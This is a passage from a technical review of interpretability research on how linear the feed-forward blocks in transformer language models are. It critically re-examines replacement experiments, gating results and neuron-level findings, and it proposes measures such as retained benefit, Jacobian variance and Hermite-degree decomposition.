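A cheap replacement can also mean that the block contributes little in the first place. To find out, one has to compare the linear map with deleting the block or, better, with always returning the block's average output. The average output is itself a linear map, the best one whose matrix is zero. With $L_{\text{full}}$, $L_{\text{lin}}$ and $L_{\text{mean}}$ for the model's loss with the intact block, the linear map and the average output, the share of the block's benefit that the linear map keeps is

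$$K = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{lin}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

$K$ is 1 if the map is as good as the block, 0 if it is only as good as a constant, and negative if it is worse than a constant.

Suppose replacing a block with a linear map raises perplexity by 2%. If replacing it with its average output raises perplexity by 30%, the linear map keeps 92% of the block's benefit, measured in log perplexity. If the average output raises perplexity by only 4%, the map keeps about half.

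Neither Balogh nor Whipp reports this comparison, so their results don't show how much of a block's effect is linear. Balogh writes that the linear approximation captures more than 96% of the effect of the middle blocks. This figure seems to be 100% minus a perplexity increase of under 4%, which is relative to the whole model's perplexity rather than to the block's contribution. The true share could be 96%, but it could also be 40%. Computing it would take one more evaluation run per block.

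Zhao and colleagues did make such a comparison, in BERT, and got the opposite impression. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with their linear approximations one after another, starting from the last layer. In a second series, they removed the blocks instead. After each step, they fine-tuned the model on a natural language inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The models with replaced blocks and those with removed blocks performed about equally well, so in terms of $K$ the linear maps kept roughly nothing. Zhao and colleagues concluded that only the nonlinear part of the blocks matters for performance.

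That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. During fine-tuning, the rest of the model can learn to do whatever the missing linear maps did. The maps were also poor approximations of the blocks, because their brief training only maximised the cosine between their output and the true output, leaving the length of their output unconstrained. Finally, with 983 test examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a modest advantage for the linear maps could easily go undetected.

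Still, the result is a serious reason not to treat a small drop in performance after replacement as evidence that a block is linear. The BERT result and Balogh's can both be right if many blocks can be removed one at a time with little effect. Using a linear map would then do little harm in GPT-2 Medium for the same reason that it helped little in BERT.

### Fine-tuning and the claim that some blocks are harmful

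The single-block tests give only weak evidence for Balogh's claim that the nonlinear blocks in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". Replacing a block outright with a linear map did not lower perplexity in any of the six models. A gate that chose between the block and the linear map for each token lowered it slightly in a few blocks, by at most 0.10% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.25% in GPT-2 Large. Gains this small could arise because Balogh picked the best of several gates per block and trained both the maps and the gates on the same kind of text as the test.

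The main evidence comes from replacing several blocks and fine-tuning the rest of the model. In a small experiment, Balogh replaced the middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, working outwards from block 12. The linear maps stayed frozen, and after each replacement the rest of the model had 50 steps of training. Perplexity started at 27.17 and changed as follows:

| Blocks replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
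|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 24.79 | 24.65 | 25.13 | 25.97 | 27.17 | 28.47 | 30.81 | 32.78 | 46.71 |

Balogh concludes that five blocks can be made linear without hurting performance. But the modified models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the starting model was not. Perplexity rises with each replacement from the third on, despite the additional training. More plausibly, fine-tuning produced an early gain that the later replacements cancelled.

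A larger experiment includes the control that the small one lacks. Balogh replaced blocks 10 to 13 and fine-tuned on the training part of WikiText-103, which has 117.9 million tokens. The results, relative to the original model's perplexity of 22.98, were:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four linear maps, before fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear maps, after 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
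| Four linear maps, after further training | −13.5% |
| Original blocks, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of blocks and linear maps | −17.3% |

After equal fine-tuning, the model with linear maps has a perplexity about 1.5% higher than the original model's. If the nonlinear blocks were harmful, its perplexity should have been lower. The result suggests that four of the 24 blocks can become linear with little increase in perplexity once the rest of the model has adapted. Deleting the four blocks and fine-tuning might have worked just as well, but Balogh did not try that.

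Only the gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning. To build it, Balogh took the fine-tuned linear model, restored the nonlinear blocks alongside the linear maps, and trained gates that mix the two for each token. The gates have 262,000 parameters, about 65,000 per block. Balogh counts the result as 64% linear, based on the average gate value. But mixing a nonlinear block with a linear map, in proportions that depend on the input, gives a more flexible nonlinear function than the block alone, so the gain may come from added capacity. Balogh could check this by adding the same number of parameters in another form to the fine-tuned original model.

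The improvement was also limited to Wikipedia text. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, perplexity after 2,000 fine-tuning steps was 38.6% higher than the original model's with linear maps and 19.7% higher with gates. Balogh attributes this to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, not to linearisation. But the four linear maps alone had already raised LAMBADA perplexity by 36.7% before any fine-tuning, compared with 17.9% on WikiText. So linear maps fitted on encyclopedia articles seem to transfer poorly to fiction, even though Whipp found that the $R^2$ of newly fitted maps is much the same across genres.

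Whipp anticipated the problem with fine-tuning and gave the original block the same 200 steps as its replacement, keeping everything else in the model frozen. The figures are changes in perplexity, in points, from the untouched model:

| Block | Linear map, no fine-tuning | Linear map, fine-tuned | Original block, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −20.39 |
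| llama-160m, block 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −16.01 |

Two of the three linear maps would appear to improve the model if the last column were left out. Whipp attributes these gains to the maps adapting to Wikipedia text, which any trainable layer can do to some extent.

In GPT-2's block 1, the linear map ends at a perplexity of about 57 and the original block at about 44. This gap of more than 30% is much larger than the 1.5% in Balogh's experiment, but it mostly reflects the original block's greater capacity to learn the new domain. Whipp trained only the replaced layer, and the original block has eight times as many parameters as the linear map. Balogh trained the other 20 blocks and the attention layers, which can learn the domain equally well in both versions, so the 1.5% gap comes closer to measuring how much the nonlinearity of the four replaced blocks contributed.

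### Replacing many blocks at once

Replacing several blocks together raises perplexity much more than the single-block results suggest. Replacing any one of blocks 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium raises it by at most 2.5%, so if the increases in loss simply added up, replacing all four would raise it by at most 10.4%. The measured increase is 17.9%. For the twelve blocks from 4 to 15, the same calculation gives about 35%, but Balogh measured 246%. In nats, that is roughly four times the sum of the separate increases in loss. The evaluation text and sequence length differed between these experiments, so the ratios are approximate, but the gap is too large to be explained by those differences.

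Part of the reason is that each replacement changes the inputs to later maps, as Salfati said of whole layers. The blocks may also compensate for each other. If a later block can do what an earlier one fails to do, replacing either one alone harms the model little, but replacing both harms it much more. Little harm from replacing each block separately is therefore not evidence that a model could do without most of its nonlinearity.

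Fine-tuning for 300 steps reduced the damage from 246% to 72%. Replacing the blocks gradually, with 800 steps in total, also ended at 72%. Fine-tuning also adapted the rest of the model to Wikipedia text, so the remaining damage would be greater when compared with an equally fine-tuned original.

### Models trained without full feed-forward blocks

A trained model has learned to rely on its nonlinear blocks, so removing them afterwards may exaggerate how much a model needs them. Training without them from the start avoids this problem. The most direct test comes from *AERO* (2024), a study of language models for encrypted computation, where nonlinear operations are computationally demanding. In versions of Pythia-70M trained from scratch on program code, leaving out the activation function in every feed-forward block, which makes all the blocks linear, raised perplexity from 3.51 to 4.45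 with a context of 128 tokens. This is an increase of 27%, or 0.24 nats. With 256 tokens, the increase was 26%. Changing GELU to ReLU raised perplexity by only about 2%. So the nonlinearity matters considerably in this small model, but its exact shape matters little, much as Shazeer found when comparing activation functions.

In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Gerber (2025) trained models with about 320 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and on books. Two variants replace the usual two linear layers per block with one or none, but both keep the GELU, so neither is linear. On the Wikipedia text, the standard model reached a loss of 3.00. A wider model with one layer per block and about the same number of parameters reached 3.08, and a model with no feed-forward layers reached 3.33. Gerber trained each configuration once, with the same learning rate for all.

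Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of BERT and compared them on GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks. The standard six-layer model scored 74.5. A version without feed-forward blocks scored 69.6, and adding attention layers to restore the number of parameters raised the score to 70.9. Applying a GELU after each attention block raised this to 72.3, so part of the deficit came from the missing nonlinearity.

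With careful tuning, attention alone can come closer. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a 20-layer model without feed-forward blocks on up to 105 billion tokens and compared it with three standard models:

| Standard model has the same | Layers | Parameters | Advantage over the attention-only model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
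| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | about 0.006 |

They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model and found that the best rates differed by a factor of two. They also normalised the queries and keys inside attention, because training diverged without this. Gerber did neither, which may be why a 72-layer version without feed-forward layers did worse than a 24-layer one with far fewer parameters.

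The figure of 0.006 comes from two pairs of training runs that agree closely. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable late in training and did worse than the attention-only model. The attention-only model also needs about twice as much computation per token as the standard model of the same size. The main training text was synthetic and contained a lot of worked reasoning. On educational web pages, the gap was 0.040 nats, about twice the gap on synthetic text after a similar amount of training.

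Ndubuaku and colleagues also found that, after 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was worse only on the tokens of the questions that open each training document, where there is little earlier text to draw on. They take this as a sign that feed-forward blocks help to recall knowledge stored in the weights. However, the gap was not largest on answers that require memorised facts, as they had predicted it would be.

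The experiment shows that, in models of this size, extra attention layers can make up for most of what feed-forward blocks contribute. These results don't show that a transformer can work without nonlinearity. Attention computes its weights from the text, so 20 layers of it provide a good deal of nonlinear computation, though not within single tokens.

Balogh proposes a less radical design, with linear maps in the middle layers and larger nonlinear blocks at both ends. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) found evidence for putting the larger blocks in the middle instead. They trained models with 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters, removing the feed-forward blocks from some layers and widening the others to keep the total size the same. Concentrating the blocks in the middle 70% of layers beat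 the standard design at every size, with average gains of 1.3% to 3.8% across benchmarks. Other arrangements sometimes did better, such as keeping the blocks in the last 90% of layers in the smallest model. Concentrating them in only 10% to 30% of layers usually hurt performance.

Ikeda and colleagues did not test Balogh's design, because they removed blocks instead of making them linear, and none of their models had blocks at both ends but not in the middle. Their results still show that how much replacing a block harms a trained model is a poor guide to where a new model needs one. Replacing the first block in a trained model can be disastrous because every later layer depends on that block's output, but a model trained without a feed-forward block in the first layer never develops this dependence.

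## How nonlinearity varies from token to token

Replacing a middle block of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raises perplexity by about 2%. The increase in loss could be 0.02 nats at every token, or 0.4 nats at one token in twenty and zero elsewhere. One can investigate this by comparing the block's derivatives at different tokens, or the model's loss at each token with and without the linear map.

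### The block near one input

Add a small vector $h$ to the input of a standard block. The number that enters the activation function of neuron $i$, $z_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$, changes by $w_i\cdot h$. The neuron's value changes by about $\sigma'(z_i)\,w_i\cdot h$, and the output moves by that multiple of $v_i$. Adding up the neurons gives

$$\text{FF}(x+h) - \text{FF}(x) \approx \sum_i \sigma'(z_i)\,v_i w_i^\top h = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(\sigma'(z))\,W_{\text{in}}\,h = J(x)\,h.$$

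With ReLU, the slopes $\sigma'(z_i)$ stay constant, and the approximation is exact, until some neuron switches. If $S$ is the set of active neurons at $x$, the block computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \Big(\sum_{i\in S} v_i w_i^\top\Big)x + \sum_{i\in S} b_i v_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

for every input with the same active set. A ReLU block is therefore exactly linear around almost every input. The exceptions are the points where some $z_i$ is exactly zero, which form one flat boundary (a hyperplane) per neuron. These boundaries cut the input space into regions, each with its own matrix. A ReLU block of the smallest GPT-2's size has 3,072 boundaries in 768 dimensions, which can create more than $10^{700}$ regions, so two different tokens in a text will rarely fall in the same one.

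GELU's slope varies smoothly between about −0.13 and 1.13, so the block's Jacobian $J(x)$ changes a little with every step in the input. In a gated block, each hidden value is a product of two terms that both depend on the input, so $J(x)$ keeps changing even where no gate switches.

To measure how much the local matrix varies, let $\bar J$ be its average over tokens and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs, and define

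$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (J(x)-\bar J)\,\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\,\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The factor $\Sigma^{1/2}$ gives little weight to directions in which the inputs hardly vary. $V$ is 0 if every token has the same matrix and 1 if the matrices average to zero. For a single ReLU neuron, $V$ is simply the share of tokens on which the neuron is off.

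A small $V$ guarantees a good linear fit, at least for Gaussian inputs. In that case $\bar J$ is the best linear map, so the remainder has the Jacobian $J(x)-\bar J$. A function of Gaussian inputs with no linear part has a variance of at most half its average squared slope, and it follows that

$$R^2_{\text{lin}} \ge 1 - \frac{V}{2-V}.$$

The reverse does not hold. The function $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$, which a straight line fits almost perfectly, has a $V$ of about 1/3.

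Here is a block with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

| Active neurons | Where | $J(x)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1 > \lvert x_2\rvert$ | (2, 0) | $2x_1$ |
| Only the first | $x_2 > \lvert x_1\rvert$ | (1, 1) | $x_1+x_2$ |
| Only the second | $x_2 < -\lvert x_1\rvert$ | (1, −1) | $x_1-x_2$ |
| Neither | $x_1 < -\lvert x_2\rvert$ | (0, 0) | 0 |

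At the input (3, 1), both neurons are active and the output is 6. At (1, 3), the output is 4, but the matrix from the first input would give 2. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, each region holds a quarter of the tokens. The average matrix is then (1, 0). The matrices have an average squared size of 2 and an average squared distance from the average matrix of 1, so $V$ is 0.5. The inequality guarantees an $R^2$ of at least 0.67, and the actual value is 0.73. If every token satisfied $x_1 > |x_2|$, $V$ would be 0 and the block would be linear on that text.

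There seem to be no published values of $V$ for language models, though averaging the Jacobians of a small model over 10,000 tokens takes little computing. In the ReLU model of Geva and colleagues, a typical input activates 10% to 50% of the neurons. If every neuron were active equally often and their weights were unrelated, $V$ for that model would be roughly between 0.5 and 0.9.

### Three results about local linearity

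Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) give the general theory of such regions in *Mad Max*. They write each layer as a maximum of several linear functions, just as ReLU is the maximum of 0 and $z$, and prove that a network of such layers applies one linear map in each region of its input space. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU and similar activation functions, but it applies to smooth ones such as GELU only as an approximation. It does not directly cover a whole transformer, because attention and normalisation multiply or divide input-dependent quantities by one another.

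The theorem places no limit on how nonlinear a network can be. Balestriero and Baraniuk note that a function of this kind is globally linear only if it has a single region. They also prove that one ReLU layer followed by a linear layer can approximate any continuous function, with an error bound that shrinks as the number of hidden neurons grows. A ReLU feed-forward block has this form, so the result applies to it even though the block is linear within each region.

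*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) presents linear maps that reproduce the output of entire language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with a relative error of about one millionth. The method freezes every nonlinear factor at the value it takes for one input. Normalisation becomes division by a fixed number, attention uses fixed weights, and in a gated block the SiLU output becomes a fixed multiplier of the other projection. The resulting function is linear in the input embeddings. Its derivative, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, consists of one matrix per token.

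These matrices reproduce the output only at the input where Golden computed them. Take GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$. At $z = 1$, freezing $\Phi$ at 0.84 gives the line $0.84z$, which is exact there. At $z = 1.1$, the frozen line gives 0.925 and the ordinary tangent gives 0.950, while the true value is 0.951. So the detached map is less accurate than the ordinary Jacobian close to the point where it was computed. Golden states that the map does not hold in the neighbourhood of the input, that it has to be recomputed for every sequence, and that the function is not piecewise linear, so "locally linear" in the title is misleading.

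An exact matrix at one input is also no evidence of linearity, because for any function $f$ and any nonzero $x$, the matrix $f(x)\,x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $f(x)$. The matrix is not unique either, since in a gated block, freezing the other projection and the sigmoid inside SiLU instead gives a different matrix with the same output. Golden uses the matrices to interpret individual predictions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". These interpretations may be useful, but they are not evidence about whether one matrix could work for many tokens.

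Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to addressing that question. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They trained one on the inputs and one on the outputs of feed-forward blocks in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Each autoencoder keeps 32 latents active per token. An added penalty pushes the entries of the Jacobian between input and output latents towards zero, so that each output latent depends on few input latents.

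They then varied one input latent at a time, held the others fixed, and plotted the response of one output latent. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% were neither. In a larger test on the 410-million-parameter model, they lowered an input latent by 1 (the median value is 2.5). The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly in 97.7% of 10 million cases. They conclude that the block is mostly linear when expressed in these latents.

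The conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The product $uv$ is a straight line in each factor when the other is fixed, so it would score 100% on the test, yet its $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ is 0 if the factors are independent and average zero. Changing one latent out of 32 may also move most hidden neurons too little to switch them, whereas going from one token to another changes many latents at once. Another reason for caution is that Farnik and colleagues found straight lines noticeably more often with their penalty than with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The penalty makes many connections nearly zero, and a flat line counts as linear. Some of the curves with a threshold may instead make the block look more nonlinear than it is, because the output autoencoder sets a latent to zero when it drops out of the top 32, which can produce a jump even if the block responds smoothly.

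The result supports using the Jacobian to predict fairly large changes in one latent at one token. It does not show how much the Jacobian differs between tokens, which $V$ would measure.

### What the linear map costs at each token

A different approach starts from the model's predictions. Balogh defines the per-token cost as

$$\delta = L_{\text{lin}} - L_{\text{full}},$$

the loss at one position with the block's linear map minus the loss there with the original block. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median is 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile is 0.45. Balogh concludes that most computations in the block are nearly linear and that nonlinearity matters only for a thin tail of tokens.

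The average $\delta$ casts doubt on this interpretation. Replacing layer 12 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, so $\delta$ averages no more than about 0.025. But the top 5% of tokens contribute at least $0.05\times0.45 = 0.0225$ to that average, and more if their typical $\delta$ is well above 0.45. The other 95% must then average about zero or less, even though nearly half of all tokens have $\delta$ between 0.003 and 0.45. Many tokens must therefore have a clearly negative $\delta$, meaning that the linear map improves the prediction. These figures come from different samples, so the calculation is approximate, but they don't fit a distribution with a long tail on only one side.

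Individual tokens can have large positive or negative values of $\delta$ even if the block is equally nonlinear at every token. Suppose that at some position the original model gives two continuations a probability of 50% each, and the linear map changes this to 60% and 40%. If the text continues with the first, $\delta$ is $\ln(0.5/0.6) = -0.18$. If it continues with the second, $\delta$ is $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22$. The average is 0.02, about the same as the average for layer 12, but neither value is close to it.

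If the text follows the model's probabilities and the changes are small, the variance of $\delta$ is about twice its mean. A mean of 0.02 then implies a standard deviation of 0.2. If $\delta$ were normally distributed, its 95th percentile would be about 0.35, not far below the 0.45 that Balogh measured. Much of the spread in $\delta$ across tokens may therefore come from which word happened to follow, and only part from differences in how nonlinearly the block treats each token.

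Comparing the two predicted distributions directly removes this source of noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\ln\big(p(t)/q(t)\big)$, is the average of $\delta$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities $p$. In the example, it is 0.02 whichever word comes next.

### The one-hyperplane gate

Balogh tried to predict from the block's input whether a token can use the linear map. The simplest gate computes

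$$g(x) = \text{sigmoid}(w\cdot x + b)$$

and sends the token to the linear map if the result is above 0.5. This divides the input space with a single hyperplane and needs only $d+1$ parameters, or 1,025 for GPT-2 Medium. Balogh fitted $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on tens of thousands of tokens, labelling a token "linear" if its cost was at or below the median and "nonlinear" otherwise. Gates with up to 24,000 parameters did no better overall.

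The gate predicts poorly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "linear" token above a random "nonlinear" one, is between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. This is probably due partly to the labels. In the 50/50 example, the same input is labeled "linear" if the text continues one way and "nonlinear" if it continues the other, and no gate can predict which. Tokens on which the linear map changes the predictions a lot fall into both classes, because the change can greatly lower or greatly raise the loss. Labels based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be a fairer test of whether nonlinearity is predictable.

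Despite this, the gate sends 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Balogh's explanation is that the linear map barely worsens predictions for many tokens, so the gate only has to identify the few for which it does real damage. A simpler explanation is that the linear map raises perplexity by at most 2.5% in layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, even when it handles every token. Using it for a random 40% of tokens, the average share the gate sends to it in this model, should therefore raise perplexity by no more than about 1%.

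The gate still does better than choosing at random. The comparison is easiest for the first block, for which Balogh gives the necessary figures for four models. The third column below is calculated assuming that penalties add up across tokens.

| Model, block 0 | Linear map for all tokens | Same share of tokens, chosen at random | Chosen by the best gate | Share sent to the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
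| GPT-2 Large | +1.8% | +0.9% | +0.43% | 53.5% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | +2.9% | +1.57% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | +3.2% | +1.29% | 34.9% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | +2.0% | +0.13% | 8.2% |

In each case the gate cuts the expected damage by roughly half or more, so the block's input contains some information about where the linear map is safe, even if the AUC is low. The reduction may be slightly inflated because Balogh picked the best of several gates for each block.

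The 0.10% gain from the best gate in GPT-2 Medium is no larger than its standard error, which is about 0.1 percentage points with about 12,000 test tokens and a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 nats. Balogh estimates that gates in all 23 tested layers would save about 21% of the model's computation, but gives no perplexity for the model with all of them on. We would need that perplexity to judge the saving, because replacing several blocks together does much more harm than the single-block results suggest.

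### Does the need for nonlinearity belong to the word?

In Balogh's tests, thirteen features of a token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in cost. Balogh therefore rejected the initial impression that the gates separate function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words.

The most direct test used lists. Balogh collected 221 tokens whose average cost at layer 12 exceeded 0.05 over at least ten occurrences in one set of Wikipedia articles, and measured the same tokens elsewhere:

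| New text | Tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation with the old costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 31.5% | 0.041 |
| LAMBADA (fiction) | 100 | 22.0% | −0.062 |

On the other Wikipedia articles, the model predicted 26.8% of the tokens better, on average, without the nonlinear block. A list made this way is useless for deciding which tokens can skip it.

This doesn't establish that nonlinearity matters equally for all tokens, because ten occurrences per token are too few. With a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the average over ten occurrences has a standard error of 0.06, which is larger than the list's threshold of 0.05. If every token had the same true average loss increase of 0.02, about 32% of tokens seen ten times would exceed the threshold by chance. That is nearly the same share that stayed above it in the other Wikipedia articles. So the list may consist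 largely of tokens whose samples happened to be high, and such a list could not carry over to other articles even if tokens differed by a few hundredths of a nat. The correlations are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.10. Repeating the test with several hundred occurrences per token would be much more informative.

Balogh also concludes that context carries nearly all of the signal, but the evidence for this over token identity is weaker than the paper suggests. A gate trained without the token's embedding did about as well as the full gate. In the last layer, the AUC was 0.605 without the embedding, 0.567 with the embedding alone, and 0.609 with both. But the "context" here is everything in the block's input except the raw embedding, including whatever earlier layers computed from the token itself. Balogh reports that this part has a cosine of about −0.35 with the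 token's embedding, so it must contain information about the token. The same table also lists an AUC of 0.607 for a "token type" gate, and Balogh doesn't explain how that gate differs from the embedding-only one.

In the first feed-forward block of a Pythia model, the input depends only on the current token, so the nonlinear remainder is the same every time a given token occurs. Its effect on the loss can still vary, because later layers use the block's output in different contexts.

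Finally, Balogh grouped 15,000 inputs into 20 clusters at each of three layers and found no cluster that was consistently linear or consistently nonlinear. In every cluster, the increase in loss from linearizing the block had a spread much larger than its mean. But if chance in the next word alone produces a spread of 0.2 around a mean of 0.02, no cluster could have appeared consistent.

### Neuron 2123

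The pattern around neuron 2123, in the last block of the smallest GPT-2 (block 11), looks much clearer. Balogh found this neuron by fitting a linear map, computing the length of the nonlinear remainder for each of 500,000 tokens, and looking for hidden neurons that are active on tokens with a short remainder and silent on tokens with a long one, or the reverse. A neuron counts as active if its GELU output exceeds 0.1.

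Neuron 2123 is active on 0.4% of tokens in the quarter with the shortest remainders, and on 80.7% of tokens in the 5% with the longest. The seven usually active neurons show the opposite pattern and are active less often on tokens with the longest remainders. Neuron 2, for instance, falls from 99.1% to 26.1%. Balogh calls these seven neurons a consensus and sorts the tokens by how many of the seven are active. The last column below is calculated from Balogh's figures.

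| Active among the seven | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 active | Average output length | Rise in perplexity without the block | Share of the total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% | 20% |
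| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% | 16% |

Balogh interprets this as binary routing, in which the block does little more than a linear map would when the seven agree and switches to full nonlinear processing when they don't.

The removal results don't test that interpretation, because Balogh set the block's entire output to zero, including its linear part. A linear block with larger output vectors on some tokens could show the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require replacing the block with its linear map and reporting how much the model's performance drops for each row of the table.

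The figures also don't support Balogh's stronger claim that the block contributes only noise when all seven neurons are active and could be skipped there. Removing the block still raises perplexity by 10.1% on those tokens. Tokens with at least five of the seven active are so common that they account for about 61% of the total increase in loss from removing the block. Part of these increases may come from losing the block's average output, which a constant could replace.

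In the first of Balogh's two controls, each of 1,000 random trials combined seven frequently active neurons with one rarely active neuron. None reproduced the fall from 94.7% to 0.5%, a range of about 94 percentage points; the largest range in any trial was 53.5 points. But 220 of the trials had a higher "exclusivity" than the real group. Exclusivity is the share of tokens on which only one of two neurons is active, among tokens on which at least one is. The 95.7% exclusivity of neurons 2123 and 2 is weaker evidence of a strict either-or rule than it sounds, because neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 on 78.3%, and two independent neurons with those rates would score 89%. Better evidence of a connection is that the two are active together on 18,259 tokens, compared with about 44,200 expected if they were independent.

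The random trials are also an uneven comparison. Balogh chose the real neurons from 3,072 because their activity changed most with the length of the remainder, while the trials involved no such search. The other control, an untrained GPT-2, has a similar weakness. Balogh reports how neuron 2123 behaves there, but the untrained model's weights are random, so its neuron 2123 doesn't correspond to the one in the trained model. Searching the untrained model for its own best group would be a stronger control. Balogh also tested only the neurons with the same numbers in GPT-2 Medium and Large, so the failed replications there leave open whether larger models have similar groups.

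Setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement, so it does not operate the switch, if there is one. Balogh calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. The table may instead reflect one continuous quantity. If all eight neurons respond to roughly the same direction of the input, with neuron 2123 responding to the opposite end, then the number of active neurons is a coarse measure of that quantity, and every column would change gradually, as it does. Comparing the eight input weight vectors would help test this explanation.

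The last block is also an odd model of nonlinear processing. Balogh found the pattern most fully developed there, and its remainder is the longest of any block. But its outputs are also long, and in Whipp's survey it is closer to linear than blocks 7 to 9, with an $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ of 0.71 compared with their 0.22 to 0.27. Balogh found less developed versions of the pattern in some of blocks 7 to 9 and none in blocks 4 to 6, which score between 0.30 and 0.58.

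### No clean regions, or a switch?

Balogh's two papers measure different things, although their findings seem to contradict each other. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* finds no identifiable regions where nonlinearity matters. It tries to predict from the block's input how much linearizing the block worsens GPT-2 Medium's prediction at each token, which also depends on the next word in the text and on how later layers use the block's output. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* finds a nearly binary rule. It predicts the length of the remainder in the smallest GPT-2 from the block's hidden neurons. That length should be much easier to predict, because it depends only on the block's input and the hidden neurons produce it.

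Even so, the binary rule is not very predictive. With eight neurons reduced to on or off, Balogh could tell whether a token's remainder was in the longest quarter with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "no". The exact activations gave 78.8%, which Balogh takes as evidence that the decision is binary. But both versions beat the 75% baseline by only about four points, so the comparison has little room to show a difference.

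The length of the remainder also need not track the increase in loss, because the later layers may be insensitive to the direction of a long remainder and very sensitive to that of a short one. One could measure the remainder's length, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the increase in loss for the same tokens in the same block, and train the same gate to predict each. If the gate could predict the divergence but not the increase in loss, chance in the next word would explain most of the first paper's negative results. If it could predict only the length, the neurons around 2123 would indicate when the block departs from a linear map, but not when the departure affects the model's predictions.

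The claim of a switch can also be tested directly by fitting a linear map only to tokens on which the seven neurons are active. If block 11 is nearly linear on those tokens, the map should reach an $R^2$ well above 0.71 on new tokens of the same kind.

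## What the nonlinear remainder consists of

If the nonlinear remainder were a short list of products, such as "this word is a negation" times "the context is negative", one matrix and the list would describe the whole block. Whipp and Balogh looked for simple structure of this kind in small trained models and found little. But both searches were narrow and could have missed a remainder made entirely of products.

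### Splitting a function by degree

For a standard normal input $x$, the Hermite polynomials

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = \frac{x^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3 = \frac{x^3-3x}{\sqrt6},\ \dots$$

each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. A function with finite variance is a weighted sum of them,

$$f(x) = c_0 + c_1h_1(x) + c_2h_2(x) + \dots,\qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,h_k(x)],$$

and its variance is $c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots$. The sum up to degree $n$ is the best polynomial of that degree, so $c_1$ gives the best linear fit, and the later terms divide up the remainder.

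For the neuron $\max(0, x+b)$, integration by parts gives $c_1 = \Phi(b)$, $c_2 = \varphi(b)/\sqrt2$, $c_3 = -b\,\varphi(b)/\sqrt6$ and $c_4 = (b^2-1)\,\varphi(b)/\sqrt{24}$. The shares of variance are:

| Constant $b$ | Inputs with the neuron active | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 43% | 14% | 0% | 6% |
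| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 26% | 34% | 19% | 12% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 54% |

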